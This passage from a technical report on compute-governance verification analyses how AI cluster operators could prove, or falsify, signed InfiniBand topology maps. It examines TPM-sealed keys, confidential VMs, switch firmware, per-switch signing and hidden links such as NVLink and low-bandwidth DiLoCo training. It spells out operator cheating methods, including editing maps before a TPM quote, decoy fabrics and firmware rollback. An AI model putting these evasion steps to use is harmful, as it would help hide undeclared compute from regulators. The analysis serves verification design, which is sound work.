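A key sealed to approved measurements gives an outsider more protection, because a doctored system can't use it. The measurements must include OpenSM's libraries and any plugins. Linux can record a hash of each program as it starts, but the starting order varies, so the key might become unavailable after an ordinary restart. A single read-only image avoids this problem, because the machine can measure all of it at once during boot. The image also keeps an administrator from starting a simulator on the signer.

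A stripped-down OpenSM would suit this design better than a full UFM installation. UFM comes with a web interface, databases, telemetry and plugins, and NVIDIA's instructions often have administrators log in and edit its files. UFM also changes frequently, and NVIDIA's revision history lists eight versions of its manual dated 2025. If each came with new software, someone would have had to examine and approve new measurements about every six weeks.

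Settings are another difficulty, because a hash taken at boot would miss any later changes to them. *Optional Configurations* lists about 90 OpenSM settings that an operator can change while the subnet manager is running, including the interval between sweeps, the routing method and a limit on link width. The image could accept changes through a narrow interface and include the current values in every signed statement, so that the operator could still tune the network but could not hide the changes.

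Operators would probably object most to being unable to log in to the subnet manager. If it failed in the middle of a training run, their engineers would want to examine it, and thousands of GPUs might be idle while they worked. Operators could keep an ordinary UFM server as an emergency standby, but using it would leave a gap in the signed chain.

A sealed key doesn't make the server tamper-proof. On many servers the TPM is a separate chip on the main board, and an operator with physical access could try to interfere with its connection to the processor and send the TPM the measurements of approved software. This takes more skill than editing a file, but a company that runs a large cluster could hire someone to do it.

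#### A confidential virtual machine

The third option runs the signer in a confidential virtual machine on the operator's server. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can normally read their memory. Recent server processors from AMD and Intel can encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor and the server's root account can't read it. The processor also signs a report containing a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents.

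The report has a 64-byte field for data that the virtual machine supplies. A topology statement's 32-byte digest would fit there and would link the map to the measured code, much as a TPM quote does. As with any isolated signer, the subnet manager has to run inside the virtual machine too.

The main advantage over a sealed key on a dedicated server is that administrators could keep full root access to the rest of the server and use it for monitoring and UFM's other functions. The verifier would have to examine only the small system inside the virtual machine.

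This system still depends on the operator's hardware for all its information about the fabric. Its packets pass through an adapter that the hypervisor assigns, then along the operator's cables to the operator's switches. The adapter usually exchanges data with the virtual machine through memory that the hypervisor can also read and change, so the hypervisor could rewrite an unsigned reply without the virtual machine detecting it. Newer hardware can extend the virtual machine's protection to an authenticated adapter, but that adapter still sends and receives management packets unencrypted.

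An operator could therefore connect a genuine, correctly measured subnet manager to a computer that imitates a fabric. The deception would be the same as with ibsim, except that the false replies would come from outside the protected machine. It would be detectable if adapters and switches signed their replies.

The operator could also start two copies of the approved virtual machine and connect one to the real fabric and the other to a decoy. Both would produce valid reports. A verifier can insist on one registered key and an unbroken chain of statements, but this doesn't help if the operator registered the copy connected to the decoy. An inspector should therefore be present at registration and check some of the cables against the first signed map.

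In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated the memory protection on both AMD and Intel processors. These attacks are a bigger problem for topology attestation than for ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer may be willing to assume that the cloud company won't tamper with its own servers, but a topology attestation is meant to check the operator, who has physical access to the server that signs it. An operator that extracted the signing key once could sign false maps on another machine until the verifier found out.

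### Security profiles and health scores

NVIDIA's 2026 security features for UFM might seem to offer another source of assurance. They include the one-click profiles and Continuous Security Verification, a diagnostic feature that NVIDIA says gives users a "Security Health Score" and instructions for fixing any problems it finds.

The administrator chooses a profile by changing one number in a configuration file and restarting UFM:

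| Profile | Intended for | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0, General | A single tenant | No additional security controls |
| 1, Bare Metal Cloud | Clouds that rent whole servers to several customers | Limits default membership of the management partition and checks partition assignments |
| 2, Secured Bare Metal Cloud | The same, with stricter security | Adds randomised management keys, a list of allowed subnet managers and limits on management traffic |

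UFM will not start in profile 2 unless the administrator has listed the allowed subnet managers. This guards against a common omission, but the administrator writes the list and can return to profile 0 the same way.

The verification feature checks whether the settings are sensible. NVIDIA's *Security Tab* describes it as a feature for cloud providers, which an administrator runs by pressing a button and choosing how much detail to include. NVIDIA's announcement says it audits logs as well as the configuration files. A sample result from NVIDIA contains an error because the M_Key protection level is 0, a warning because a limit on management traffic is off, and a note that the current profile assumes a single tenant.

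A cloud company could use this program to find mistakes before a customer exploits them. An outside verifier would still learn very little about the map from a good score. The program reads files the operator wrote, on a machine the operator controls, and the sample result has no signature or nonce. An operator could correct its settings for the test and change them back afterwards, or edit the result.

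The score also measures whether tenants can interfere with the fabric or with each other, which is a separate matter from whether the topology statement is accurate. An AI developer with its own cluster could score well while leaving a thousand GPUs out of its declaration, or report every GPU accurately and score badly because it had no tenants and hadn't turned on the relevant protections. A verifier might reasonably ask for the report as background, since weak settings make an intruder a more plausible explanation for a false map, but it shouldn't treat a high score as support for the topology statement.

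### The case for signing on the host

Host signing has advantages. The software that would produce the map already runs at the required scale. NVIDIA presents UFM as a system for fabrics with tens of thousands of GPUs and thousands of switches, and its settings for large fabrics let the subnet manager use 24 threads to calculate routes. Signing would also add very little work, since even at one statement every five minutes, the server would only hash about a megabyte of records and produce a few signatures each time.

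The operator could also keep all its routing features, including adaptive routing, which NVIDIA's embedded subnet manager lacks. By default, UFM enables the manager for SHARP, a system in which switches combine results from many GPUs in transit. Developers use adaptive routing and SHARP to speed up training, so they would strongly resist a verification scheme that required them to give up either.

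A basic declaration requires no new hardware. An operator could add a signing program to its existing server and standby server, register two keys and start sending statements. Much of this work would carry over to a better-protected signer later, including the record format, the verifier's software and the rules for judging changes.

Starting early would also create a history, since signing every five minutes would produce about 26,000 statements over a three-month training run. A dishonest operator would have to decide at the beginning which racks to hide and then keep later statements consistent with that choice, without knowing which ones an inspector would compare with purchase records, repair notices or the equipment itself. The signatures wouldn't prove that any statement was true, but the operator could not revise the statements after learning what the inspector had found.

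The main risk is that officials could mistake a technically impressive signature for proof. This would be less likely if the regulator called the result a "signed declaration" and reserved "attestation" for statements that come with evidence about the code.

Whether a declaration is enough depends on what it replaces. A signed map would have given the US Commerce Department more detail and a firmer basis for penalties than the quarterly emails it proposed in 2024. A treaty between rival states would have to account for a government that helps its own companies cheat. Such a government could supply engineers for a hardware attack and shield the company from penalties for false statements, so the other side would have little reason to rely on a signature from the company's own server.

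## Moving the subnet manager into secure-booted switch firmware

An operator has less control over a switch than over an ordinary server, because the switch's maker writes its operating system and may hold the keys for secure boot. If the subnet manager ran on a switch and signed its map there, an administrator might be unable to replace the program or edit its output. NVIDIA already sells switches that can run a subnet manager. But its newest generation appears to lack the feature, and the boot measurements those switches report would not identify the subnet manager's code anyway.

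### Two kinds of switch firmware

A managed InfiniBand switch contains two kinds of processor, and people call the software on both "firmware." The switch chips forward packets, and each runs its own firmware, which includes the management agent. The management processor is a small general-purpose computer in the same box. It runs an operating system, and an embedded subnet manager runs as a program on it.

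NVIDIA publishes tested combinations of software for its Quantum-X800 clusters, which use the Quantum-3 switch chip and run at 800 gigabits per second per port. The latest combination includes version 25.03.1014 of the NVOS operating system and version 35.2020.1138 of the chip firmware. NVIDIA ships the chip firmware as part of NVOS, but the two run on different processors.

A verifier needs evidence about both the management processor and the switch chip's firmware. If someone had altered the chip firmware to report an active port as down, an embedded subnet manager would receive that false status from its own switch and sign it. Measurements from the management processor would not reveal the problem, even if they were all correct.

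Some switches cannot run an embedded subnet manager. NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* covers three 64-port models. The QM9700 and QM9701 are "internally managed" and have a subnet manager on board. The QM9790 has no management network port or console, and its owner manages it externally, for example with UFM.

### Support in Quantum-2 and Quantum-3 switches

The QM9700 belongs to the Quantum-2 generation, which runs at 400 gigabits per second per port. Its embedded subnet manager is part of the MLNX-OS operating system and is off by default. An administrator can turn the subnet manager on with one command and set its priority with another.

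According to NVIDIA, a subnet manager running on a switch can manage up to 2,048 nodes. If each GPU's adapter port counts as a node, that covers 256 eight-GPU servers. At NVIDIA's rating for its Rubin servers, 2,048 GPUs can perform about 3.6 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly a third of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. The clusters of most interest to a regulator would therefore be too big for it to manage.

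Besides adaptive routing and SHARP, the embedded version lacks congestion control, which slows senders down when a link is overloaded. It also doesn't let switches reroute traffic around a failed link by themselves, and it can't manage a Dragonfly+ network, in which groups of switches connect directly to other groups. The operator of a small cluster might accept these limits in return for a better signature, but they would slow down a large training cluster.

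NVIDIA's own pages seem to conflict on whether Quantum-3 switches can run a subnet manager. In July 2025, a user asked about the 144-port Q3400 switch in the NVIDIA forum thread *Can I install and activate Subnet Manager on NVOS*. The reply was that NVOS does not support a subnet manager and that the fabric would need UFM or a dedicated server. A later thread, *When connecting the CX8 NIC to the Q3400 switch*, contains the same answer. Yet a feature table in NVIDIA's NVOS manual for InfiniBand switches lists "OpenSM" next to "Subnet manager".

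The rest of the manual supports the forum answers. The contents list on NVIDIA's *IPoIB Commands* page, last updated in June 2026, has InfiniBand chapters on interfaces, IP traffic, diagnostics, fabric information and routing between subnets, but none on running a subnet manager. In the second forum thread, the user tried an MLNX-OS-style subnet manager command on the switch and got "command not found". NVIDIA also gives every Quantum-X800 switch a separate InfiniBand port dedicated to UFM, which is consistent with the forum answers.

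The table entry may be left over from another product, since the same overview defines NVOS as software for NVLink switches, or it may just name the subnet manager that the switch works with. The contents list is for manual version 25.02.8008, which NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.8008* (2026) dates to April. The later 25.03 release could differ, but NVIDIA's list of tested software for it still has OpenSM and UFM as separate components. Quantum-3 switches therefore probably have no supported embedded subnet manager.

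It may be possible to run an unsupported subnet manager on the switch. The user in the first thread found an OpenSM package in the default software source for NVOS and installed it, though it did not work well even with a single adapter attached. This also shows that an administrator can add programs to the switch without replacing its operating system, which is a problem for anyone relying on its boot measurements.

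### What the switch measures when it starts

NVOS uses measured boot. NVIDIA's *TPM* lists the three registers it fills:

| Register | What it covers | What takes the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | UEFI, the firmware that starts the management processor | UEFI itself, at power-on |
| PCR 4 | Two boot loaders, Shim and GRUB, and then the kernel | UEFI measures Shim, Shim measures GRUB, and GRUB measures the kernel |
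| PCR 7 | The secure boot policy, including the certificates that approve boot software | UEFI and Shim |

Leaving out some standard marker entries, the value of PCR 4 after start-up is:

$$\text{PCR}_4 = H(H(H(0 \,\|\, h_{\text{Shim}}) \,\|\, h_{\text{GRUB}}) \,\|\, h_{\text{kernel}})$$

Each *h* is the hash of one program. The chain ends at the kernel, which then starts the switch's ordinary programs, such as its command line and web interface. An embedded subnet manager would be among them. NVIDIA lists no register for these programs or their settings, so an administrator could change them without affecting the measurements:

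| Change by the operator | PCR 0 | PCR 4 | PCR 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different UEFI firmware | Changes | Same | Same |
| Different kernel | Same | Changes | Same |
| Boot software approved with a different certificate | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Doctored subnet manager | Same | Same | Same |
| New route file or subnet manager settings | Same | Same | Same |
| Map edited after the sweep | Same | Same | Same |

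The last three changes matter most for a topology statement. Secure boot would not stop them either if it ended at the same point.

Even for the early stages, a verifier needs reference values to compare against, and NVIDIA's published ones do not cover InfiniBand switches. For NVLink switch trays, which also run NVOS, NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) promises reference values for PCR 0 and PCR 7 but not PCR 4. If InfiniBand switches followed the same pattern, the verifier could check the firmware and boot policy but not the kernel.

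A newer feature, described in NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*, helps by letting an administrator export the boot event log, which records the individual measurements behind each register. The verifier can recalculate the registers from the log, check them against the quote, and compare each hash with the matching file in a copy of the NVOS release. The same page lists the registers a quote can include as 1 to 30, which would exclude PCR 0. This is probably a mistake in the manual, but the verifier should test it on a real switch.

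### Why the map's hash can't go in the nonce field

One shortcut would be to use the digest of a topology statement as the nonce for a TPM quote. The NVOS command that produces the quote accepts a nonce of up to 512 bits from whoever runs it, and the TPM signs that value along with the registers. The digest would fit, and the quote would still be fresh because the statement already contains the verifier's own nonce. NVIDIA would not have to change anything.

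It fails because, as on a server, the TPM signs whatever digest an administrator supplies. Suppose the operator of the example fabric wants to hide adapter C:

1. The verifier sends its nonce, and the subnet manager completes a genuine sweep.
2. The administrator deletes C's device record, its link to Switch 2 and the forwarding entries for its LID.
3. A script calculates a new digest from the remaining records and the verifier's nonce.
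4. The administrator runs the quote command with the new digest in the nonce field.
5. The TPM signs the switch's genuine boot measurements together with the false digest.

The verifier's checks all succeed. Nobody has stolen a key, exploited a bug or changed any of the switch's software. The quote command is also available over the switch's web interface, so the operator could automate the fraud for every statement.

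The signature has to come from a key that only the subnet manager can use. Having the subnet manager extend a spare register with the digest before requesting the quote would not help, because another program with root access could extend the register with a false digest.

NVOS lets owners import their own attestation certificates, which could be useful to a company that wants to identify its switches that way. But an outside verifier should accept only a certificate that chains back to the manufacturer.

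### What a sound version would need

#### Measured programs and settings

NVOS already measures the kernel, but the chain of measurements would have to continue past it. One way is to put all the switch's programs in a read-only image and divide it into blocks whose hashes form a Merkle tree. The boot loader passes the root of the tree to the kernel and records it in a register. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it and rejects any that have changed.

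The subnet manager's settings change too often to be part of the firmware image. The subnet manager could include them in every statement it signs, as in the server design, so that the verifier would see a new route file or sweep interval.

A larger difficulty is the amount of software on the switch. NVOS has several remote management interfaces, and its default installation even includes text editors. A flaw in any program with enough access could let an intruder take over the subnet manager after the switch had measured everything correctly. As on a server, isolating the subnet manager would reduce this risk. Here, the isolated environment would have only a narrow connection to the switch chip.

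#### A key that only the subnet manager can use

The subnet manager should not sign maps with the TPM key that signs quotes, because the administrator can already request signatures from that key. It needs a second key. As on a server, the TPM seals this key to the approved image, and the subnet manager locks it at start-up so that later programs can't use it. The subnet manager must also refuse to sign any map it did not produce itself, because a general-purpose "sign this file" command would bring back the problem with the nonce field.

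#### No administrator override

NVIDIA gives the default "admin" account on NVOS sudo privileges, so it can run commands as root. The manual warns that direct Linux commands may cause "undefined behavior", but NVOS evidently does not block them. A sound version of this design would restrict administrators to the documented configuration commands and remove the root shell and the ability to install packages. If the manufacturer's support engineers kept a hidden way in, the verifier would have to count it as an override.

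Operators would probably accept this more readily on a switch than on a server, since most configure switches without modifying the software. They would still lose a way to diagnose faults.

#### Rollback protection

Secure boot accepts old software if the manufacturer's signature is still valid. An operator could therefore install an old release with a known flaw and use the flaw to reach the signing key.

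NVOS makes it easy to return to an earlier release. The manual has a chapter on downgrading and documents a command that selects which installed image boots next. NVIDIA's *Appendix—Moving from MLNX-OS to NVOS* also explains how to install the system from a web server running on the operator's laptop. These tools are useful to network engineers when a release has a serious fault. For example, NVIDIA advises against NVOS 25.03.1010 because of a critical issue, and any customer running such a release might need to downgrade quickly.

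A sensible rule would let the switch start an old version but not sign with it. The TPM can keep a counter that only goes up, and the condition on the signing key can require a software version at least as high as the counter. The operator could then restore service with the old release, but the signed chain would have a gap until the switch was up to date.

Someone would have to maintain the list of approved versions. NVIDIA's tested combinations from the first release of 2025 to the latest of 2026 include nine main versions of NVOS and eight of OpenSM, so an auditor who spent three months on each could not keep up.

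#### Equally protected standbys

If the switch running the active subnet manager loses power, a standby has to take over within seconds. That standby needs the same protections and its own registered key. Otherwise, the operator could deliberately crash the protected subnet manager and let an ordinary server run the fabric.

The operator may not need a crash to move the subnet manager to an unprotected server, because an administrator could give that server a higher priority than the switches. The approved firmware image should therefore contain a fixed list of permitted subnet managers, and the verifier should treat a period without signatures as unexplained. These measures could not prevent a takeover, because an operator can always unplug the protected switch.

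Two protected switches may be enough for one fabric. For an older generation, NVIDIA recommends no more than two subnet managers per fabric, wherever they run. The two should be in different racks with separate power supplies, so that one failure does not disable both.

### What the move would and would not fix

With all these protections in place, a doctored subnet manager could not use the registered key. An administrator could not edit the map before the subnet manager signed it, or copy the key without attacking the hardware. An unprotected server allows all three, and these are its main weaknesses. Fixing them would turn a signed declaration into an attestation of the code.

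A sealed key on a locked-down server would give similar results because the mechanism is the same, but the switch has two advantages. The manufacturer supplies the same image to many customers, so one careful examination could serve many verifiers. An embedded subnet manager also reaches the first switch chip inside its own box, with no adapter or hypervisor in between that the operator could use to rewrite replies. These advantages look modest beside the 2,048-node limit and the missing features, although NVIDIA could presumably raise the limit and add the features with a faster management processor and more development.

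Moving the subnet manager into switch firmware would not help against adapters that report false GUIDs, because the embedded subnet manager sends the same queries and gets the same answers. The map would still omit networks that the subnet manager does not manage. An operator could also buy a second genuine switch, attach a small decoy fabric and register that switch with the verifier.

Physical attacks remain possible because the switch sits in the operator's building. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that attackers can test their methods in secret on a replica and use only the reliable ones on the real system. The switches are on open sale, so the operator can easily get such a replica.

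### Letting each switch sign its own ports

Another design leaves the subnet manager on its server and has every switch sign a report about itself. The operator keeps UFM, adaptive routing and SHARP, and the verifier gets evidence from machines that are harder to alter than the server. Nobody appears to sell this design, but Quantum-3 switches already have two of the main parts it needs, a management processor and a TPM.

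A program on the management processor would read the state of each port and the forwarding table from the switch chip. It would also send a NodeInfo query one hop through each active port to learn what is on the other end. For switch *i*, the signed report would be:

$$R_i = \text{Sign}_{k_i}(n \,\|\, \text{GUID}_i \,\|\, P_i \,\|\, F_i)$$

Here *n* is the verifier's nonce, *P* is the list of ports with their neighbours, and *F* is the forwarding table. In the example fabric, Switch 1 would report that port 2 leads to adapter B and that ports 3 and 4 lead to Switch 2. Switch 2 would report its ends of the same two cables. The verifier would combine the reports into a map and compare it with the subnet manager's map. If the operator had deleted adapter C from the subnet manager's map, Switch 2's report would still list it.

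Switches can already identify themselves in this way. NVIDIA's *Fabric Commands* describes an NVOS command that prints the GUID and LID of each switch chip, and its example output shows a switch with four chips, each with its own GUID and LID. Such a switch would appear as four devices in the subnet manager's map, so an inspector counting boxes would need a list of which chips share a box. The switch could sign that list too.

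This arrangement makes it harder to hide a server. In NVIDIA's Rubin reference design, each server's eight ports connect to eight different leaf switches, so an operator would need false reports from all eight to hide one server without unplugging it. A single compromised embedded subnet manager, by contrast, could omit any part of the fabric. But the switches run the same software, so an attack that worked on one would probably work on the others.

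Each cable between switches would have a signed report from both ends, but a cable between a switch and an adapter would have one only from the switch, which would have to copy the adapter's unsigned GUID. In the earlier fabric of 4,608 GPUs, half of the 9,216 cables end at an adapter, assuming one cable per adapter port. Adapters could supply the missing reports by signing their own answers, but they would need new firmware.

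| | Embedded subnet manager signs | Each switch signs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-3 support | No supported subnet manager on the switch | TPM and management processor exist, but the signing program would be new |
| Size limit | 2,048 nodes on Quantum-2 | The subnet manager's own limit, as each report covers one switch |
| Adaptive routing and SHARP | Not available | Available |
| Signatures for 100 switches | One | 100 |
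| Damage from one compromised signer | Can falsify the whole map | Can falsify one switch's ports and table |
| Forwarding tables | What the subnet manager calculated or read back | What each switch chip holds when it signs |
| Adapter GUIDs | Unsigned | Unsigned |

The reports would not all describe exactly the same moment, so if a cable failed while the switches were responding, the switch at one end might report it as up and the other as down. The verifier could query both switches again and investigate only if the conflict persisted.

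The signing program on each switch would need most of the protections an embedded subnet manager needs, including measured code, a restricted key and rollback protection. It could be much smaller, because it would not calculate routes or configure other devices. If the program failed, the fabric would keep running, so operators might be more willing to lock the program down. It also would not need a standby, since the verifier could record that one switch had not reported.

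Externally managed switches such as the QM9790 have no management processor to run the program, so the switch chip itself would have to sign. Otherwise, a fabric with a few of these switches would have unsigned gaps, and a dishonest operator could choose where to put them.

On balance, per-switch signing is the better approach for large clusters. It fits the way operators already manage Quantum-3 fabrics and spreads the evidence over many switches, but the verifier depends just as much on the switches' manufacturer.

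### The objection to trusting any one maker's chips

A signed report from an NVIDIA switch is only as trustworthy as NVIDIA, its suppliers and the governments that can pressure them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, argue that rival states should not build verification on a component that both sides must trust. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A hostile party could hide a flaw in a licensed circuit design, alter the silicon's chemical doping during manufacture, or swap the chip during packaging, and nobody could patch such a flaw after installation.

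In his working paper, Cankaya starts from a stricter assumption, that a government and all its domestic companies may be working together to cheat. Under that assumption, a state should distrust any chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after an inspection. He points to three decades of work on electronics for nuclear treaty verification, in which researchers tried to build systems that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

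The argument is strong for topology attestations. If China were checking an American cluster, NVIDIA would be on the operator's side, and the US government could press it to sign a doctored version of NVOS or certify a fake switch. Secure boot would accept the doctored software because NVIDIA had signed it. If the United States were checking a Chinese cluster of NVIDIA equipment, it might trust the signature more, but the Chinese operator could fear that the measured and locked-down software contained a way to spy on it.

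Cankaya and colleagues propose a design in which each side trusts only its own processors. The verifier's device taps the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and hashes the traffic. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, through a passive optical splitter that gives the operator a copy. The operator recalculates the hashes to check that nothing else is leaking out. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The splitter is a simple piece of fused glass, which both sides can inspect much more easily than a chip.

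The same method does not transfer well to mapping the fabric. A verifier could connect its own computer to the network, send queries and compare the answers with the operator's map, while the operator watched the traffic through a splitter. The verifier would no longer need to trust the subnet manager, but it would still rely on answers from the management agents in NVIDIA's adapters and switches. In the tapping design, the evidence is the traffic itself, which the verifier's own device captures from the cable, and the closest equivalent for topology is to follow the cables by hand.

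Their design also makes an internal map less important, because it aims to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, however the GPUs inside are connected. That depends on guards and sensors to make sure that no untapped cable or radio link connects the site to the outside, and the paper leaves this physical monitoring to others.

Trusting the vendor may be reasonable when the stakes are lower. A domestic regulator can investigate NVIDIA and punish it for helping a customer cheat. A company that rents part of a cluster already relies on NVIDIA's chips to process its data, so accepting a switch's signature adds little risk. NVIDIA has an interest in keeping its large customers happy, but signing false firmware for one would endanger its business with the others.

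Vendor signatures could also be one layer among several in a stricter scheme. Cankaya's paper rules out relying on hardware signing keys and tamper-evident seals as the sole defence, but not using them alongside other measures. In the model it adopts, cheating is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. A switch signature can raise the chance of detection when the manufacturer isn't helping the operator cheat, because the operator then needs a hardware attack or an unknown software flaw to produce a false signature.

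Cross-checking the layers works only if they are independent, and NVIDIA's are not, because the company certifies its own adapters, switches and GPUs. Suppose a verifier counts 4,608 adapter certificates, 4,608 occupied ports in the switches' reports and 4,608 GPU certificates. The matching counts would be good evidence that the operator had not tampered with just one kind of device. But an operator with NVIDIA's cooperation, or with a stolen copy of its signing keys, could falsify all three counts. Delivery records from the company that assembled the racks, or a visit by inspectors who count the servers themselves, would be stronger evidence than a fourth signature from NVIDIA.

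## Connections that a true map of one subnet does not show

If every device has answered truthfully, every port listed as down is down, and nobody has tampered with the signer, the signed map is a correct record of one InfiniBand subnet. But a regulator usually wants to know how many GPUs can work on the same model. The subnet manager finds adapters, not GPUs, and GPUs can exchange data over several kinds of link that it doesn't configure.

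### From adapters to GPUs

A map with 4,608 adapter ports indicates 4,608 GPUs only if every GPU has its own port, as in NVIDIA's Rubin design. If an operator put only four adapter ports in each eight-GPU server, 4,608 GPUs would appear as 2,304 ports. A port count can also overstate the number of GPUs, because storage servers and the subnet manager's own server can have adapters but no GPUs.

The count could be much further off with rack-scale systems, where a GPU with no adapter can send data over NVLink through a neighbour that has one. Suppose an operator buys 80 racks of 72 GPUs, or 5,760 in all, and connects only 18 adapter ports per rack. At NVIDIA's rating for its Rubin servers, together these GPUs just exceed the threshold of 10^20 operations per second in Executive Order 14110, but the map lists only 1,440 ports. A verifier that assumed one GPU per port would estimate the cluster's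 computing power at about a quarter of the threshold. Connecting so few ports would slow the network between racks.

The verifier needs to know which server each adapter is in and which GPUs are in that server. The server's processor can list the adapters and GPUs attached to it over PCIe, the standard internal connection for expansion cards, and the server's TPM could sign the list. But the operator controls the server, so a list signed there has the same weaknesses as a map signed there.

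The network adapter might be a better source of this information. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the adapter sits between the GPUs and the wider network and can read GPU memory directly. New adapter firmware could perhaps request a signed answer from each GPU and add the GPUs' identities to the adapter's own report. That report would still omit any GPU that the adapter can reach only through NVLink.

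Inspectors could also open some of the servers. If 5% of a fabric's 576 servers had undeclared GPUs, checking 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one such server.

### Links that the subnet manager doesn't configure

Engineers usually give network speeds in bits and speeds inside a server in bytes. An 800-gigabit InfiniBand port carries 100 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne give 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink on the H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and 128 for its PCIe connection.

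| Connection | Rough maximum bandwidth | Hint in the map |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink within a server or rack | 900 gigabytes per second per GPU on the H100 | None |
| Ethernet cards in the same servers | 100 gigabytes per second per card | None |
| Second InfiniBand subnet | 100 gigabytes per second per port | Sometimes an adapter's number of ports |
| Router to another subnet | 100 gigabytes per second per port | The router, but nothing behind it |
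| Cable present only between two statements | 100 gigabytes per second while connected | None, unless the signer also records changes between statements |

NVLink is the fastest of these, but in NVIDIA's systems it doesn't extend beyond a rack. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers design their training methods around this difference in speed, keeping the exchanges with the most data inside a server and spreading the rest across the slower network. NVLink can therefore hide GPUs behind a few adapters, but it can't join clusters in different rooms.

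Ethernet can connect GPUs in ways that an InfiniBand subnet map does not show. The Rubin design's Ethernet storage network has to be fast because the GPUs read training data over it. Two fabrics with no InfiniBand cable between them might share a storage system, and a program on one could then save a file of model updates for the other to read. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar indirect route, in which data goes from a GPU over PCIe to the server's processor and on to other AI chips. They expect this to be slower than normal training and suggest that chip designers could deter it further by adding delay to PCIe. Under Executive Order 14110, a fast enough Ethernet link could have made two clusters that look separate on the InfiniBand map legally count as one.

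Some operators may also build a second InfiniBand network, or "plane", that reaches the same servers. Two groups of servers could be separate on the first plane and joined on the second. If each plane has its own subnet manager, the verifier needs a signed map from each and has to know that the second plane exists. If an adapter reports two ports and the map shows only one, the verifier has reason to ask whether the other port connects to a second plane.

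Routers are easier to notice because they report their own device type. The largest clusters may need them because a subnet can have at most 65,536 LIDs, some of which InfiniBand reserves for multicast. O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, which is too many for one subnet if every GPU has its own port. For such a cluster, the verifier should collect a map from every subnet and check that each router appears in at least two maps.

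A cable added between two sweeps can't carry ordinary traffic until a subnet manager activates its ports. The longer gap between signed statements is a bigger problem. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which one 800-gigabit-per-second cable can carry in 20 seconds. An operator could connect two fabrics for a minute each night, and every weekly map would still show them as separate. If the signer also produces a statement after every heavy sweep, the connection will appear in the chain.

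### Training over slow links

If training needed the full speed of InfiniBand, a verifier could ignore slow connections between clusters. Conventional training methods nearly need that speed, because the GPUs average their updates after every step and all of them wait for the slowest. Avraham and colleagues put the usual requirements at delays under ten microseconds and bandwidth of hundreds of gigabits per second between the machines.

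Newer methods let each cluster work alone for longer. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind developed, each of *M* clusters trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps. The clusters then combine their changes:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta_{\text{old}},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right)\right)$$

Here *θ*<sub>old</sub> is the shared model at the start of the round, *θ<sub>m</sub>* is cluster *m*'s copy at the end, and OuterOpt is the rule that turns the average change into a new shared model. The clusters exchange data every *H* steps instead of every step, so the total falls by a factor of *H*.

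*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that removes most of the waiting. It divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step in the background, while a central program merges whatever has arrived. With eight groups of chips, the method matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Douillard's post about the same work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports a real run across four regions of the United States and a simulation of eight data centres in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

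Two other groups trained models over ordinary internet connections with volunteers who could join or leave at any time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method related to DiLoCo that uses compression. Avraham and colleagues divided their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages, so no participant held all of it.

| Run | Model | Computers | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
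| Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | 12 billion parameters | Chips in four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 groups at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs | 500 megabits per second in, 110 out | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Hundreds of megabits per second | 63% of a data-centre baseline |

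Progress since 2025 has been quick. Lidin and colleagues compare their model, Covenant-72B, with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in 2025 on 1.2 trillion tokens. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, while Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained on a conventional cluster with nearly twice as much data, scored 65.6%. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is still well behind the frontier.

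The connection speeds given for Covenant-72B may be too low. Its software sent 64 of every 4,096 values at 14 bits each, so an update was about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at 110 megabits per second would take more than two minutes, yet the paper reports an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The speed limits may have applied to each GPU, in which case a group of eight could download at 4 gigabits per second, which is still a small fraction of the speed of one InfiniBand port.

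These runs were also much smaller than the ones regulators worry about most. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26, about 200 times as many. But a company that owns all its data centres has reliable machines and much better connections than volunteers do. With Covenant's compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes, which a 5-gigabit-per-second line could carry in 44 seconds. None of these runs tested whether a model that large would learn as well this way.

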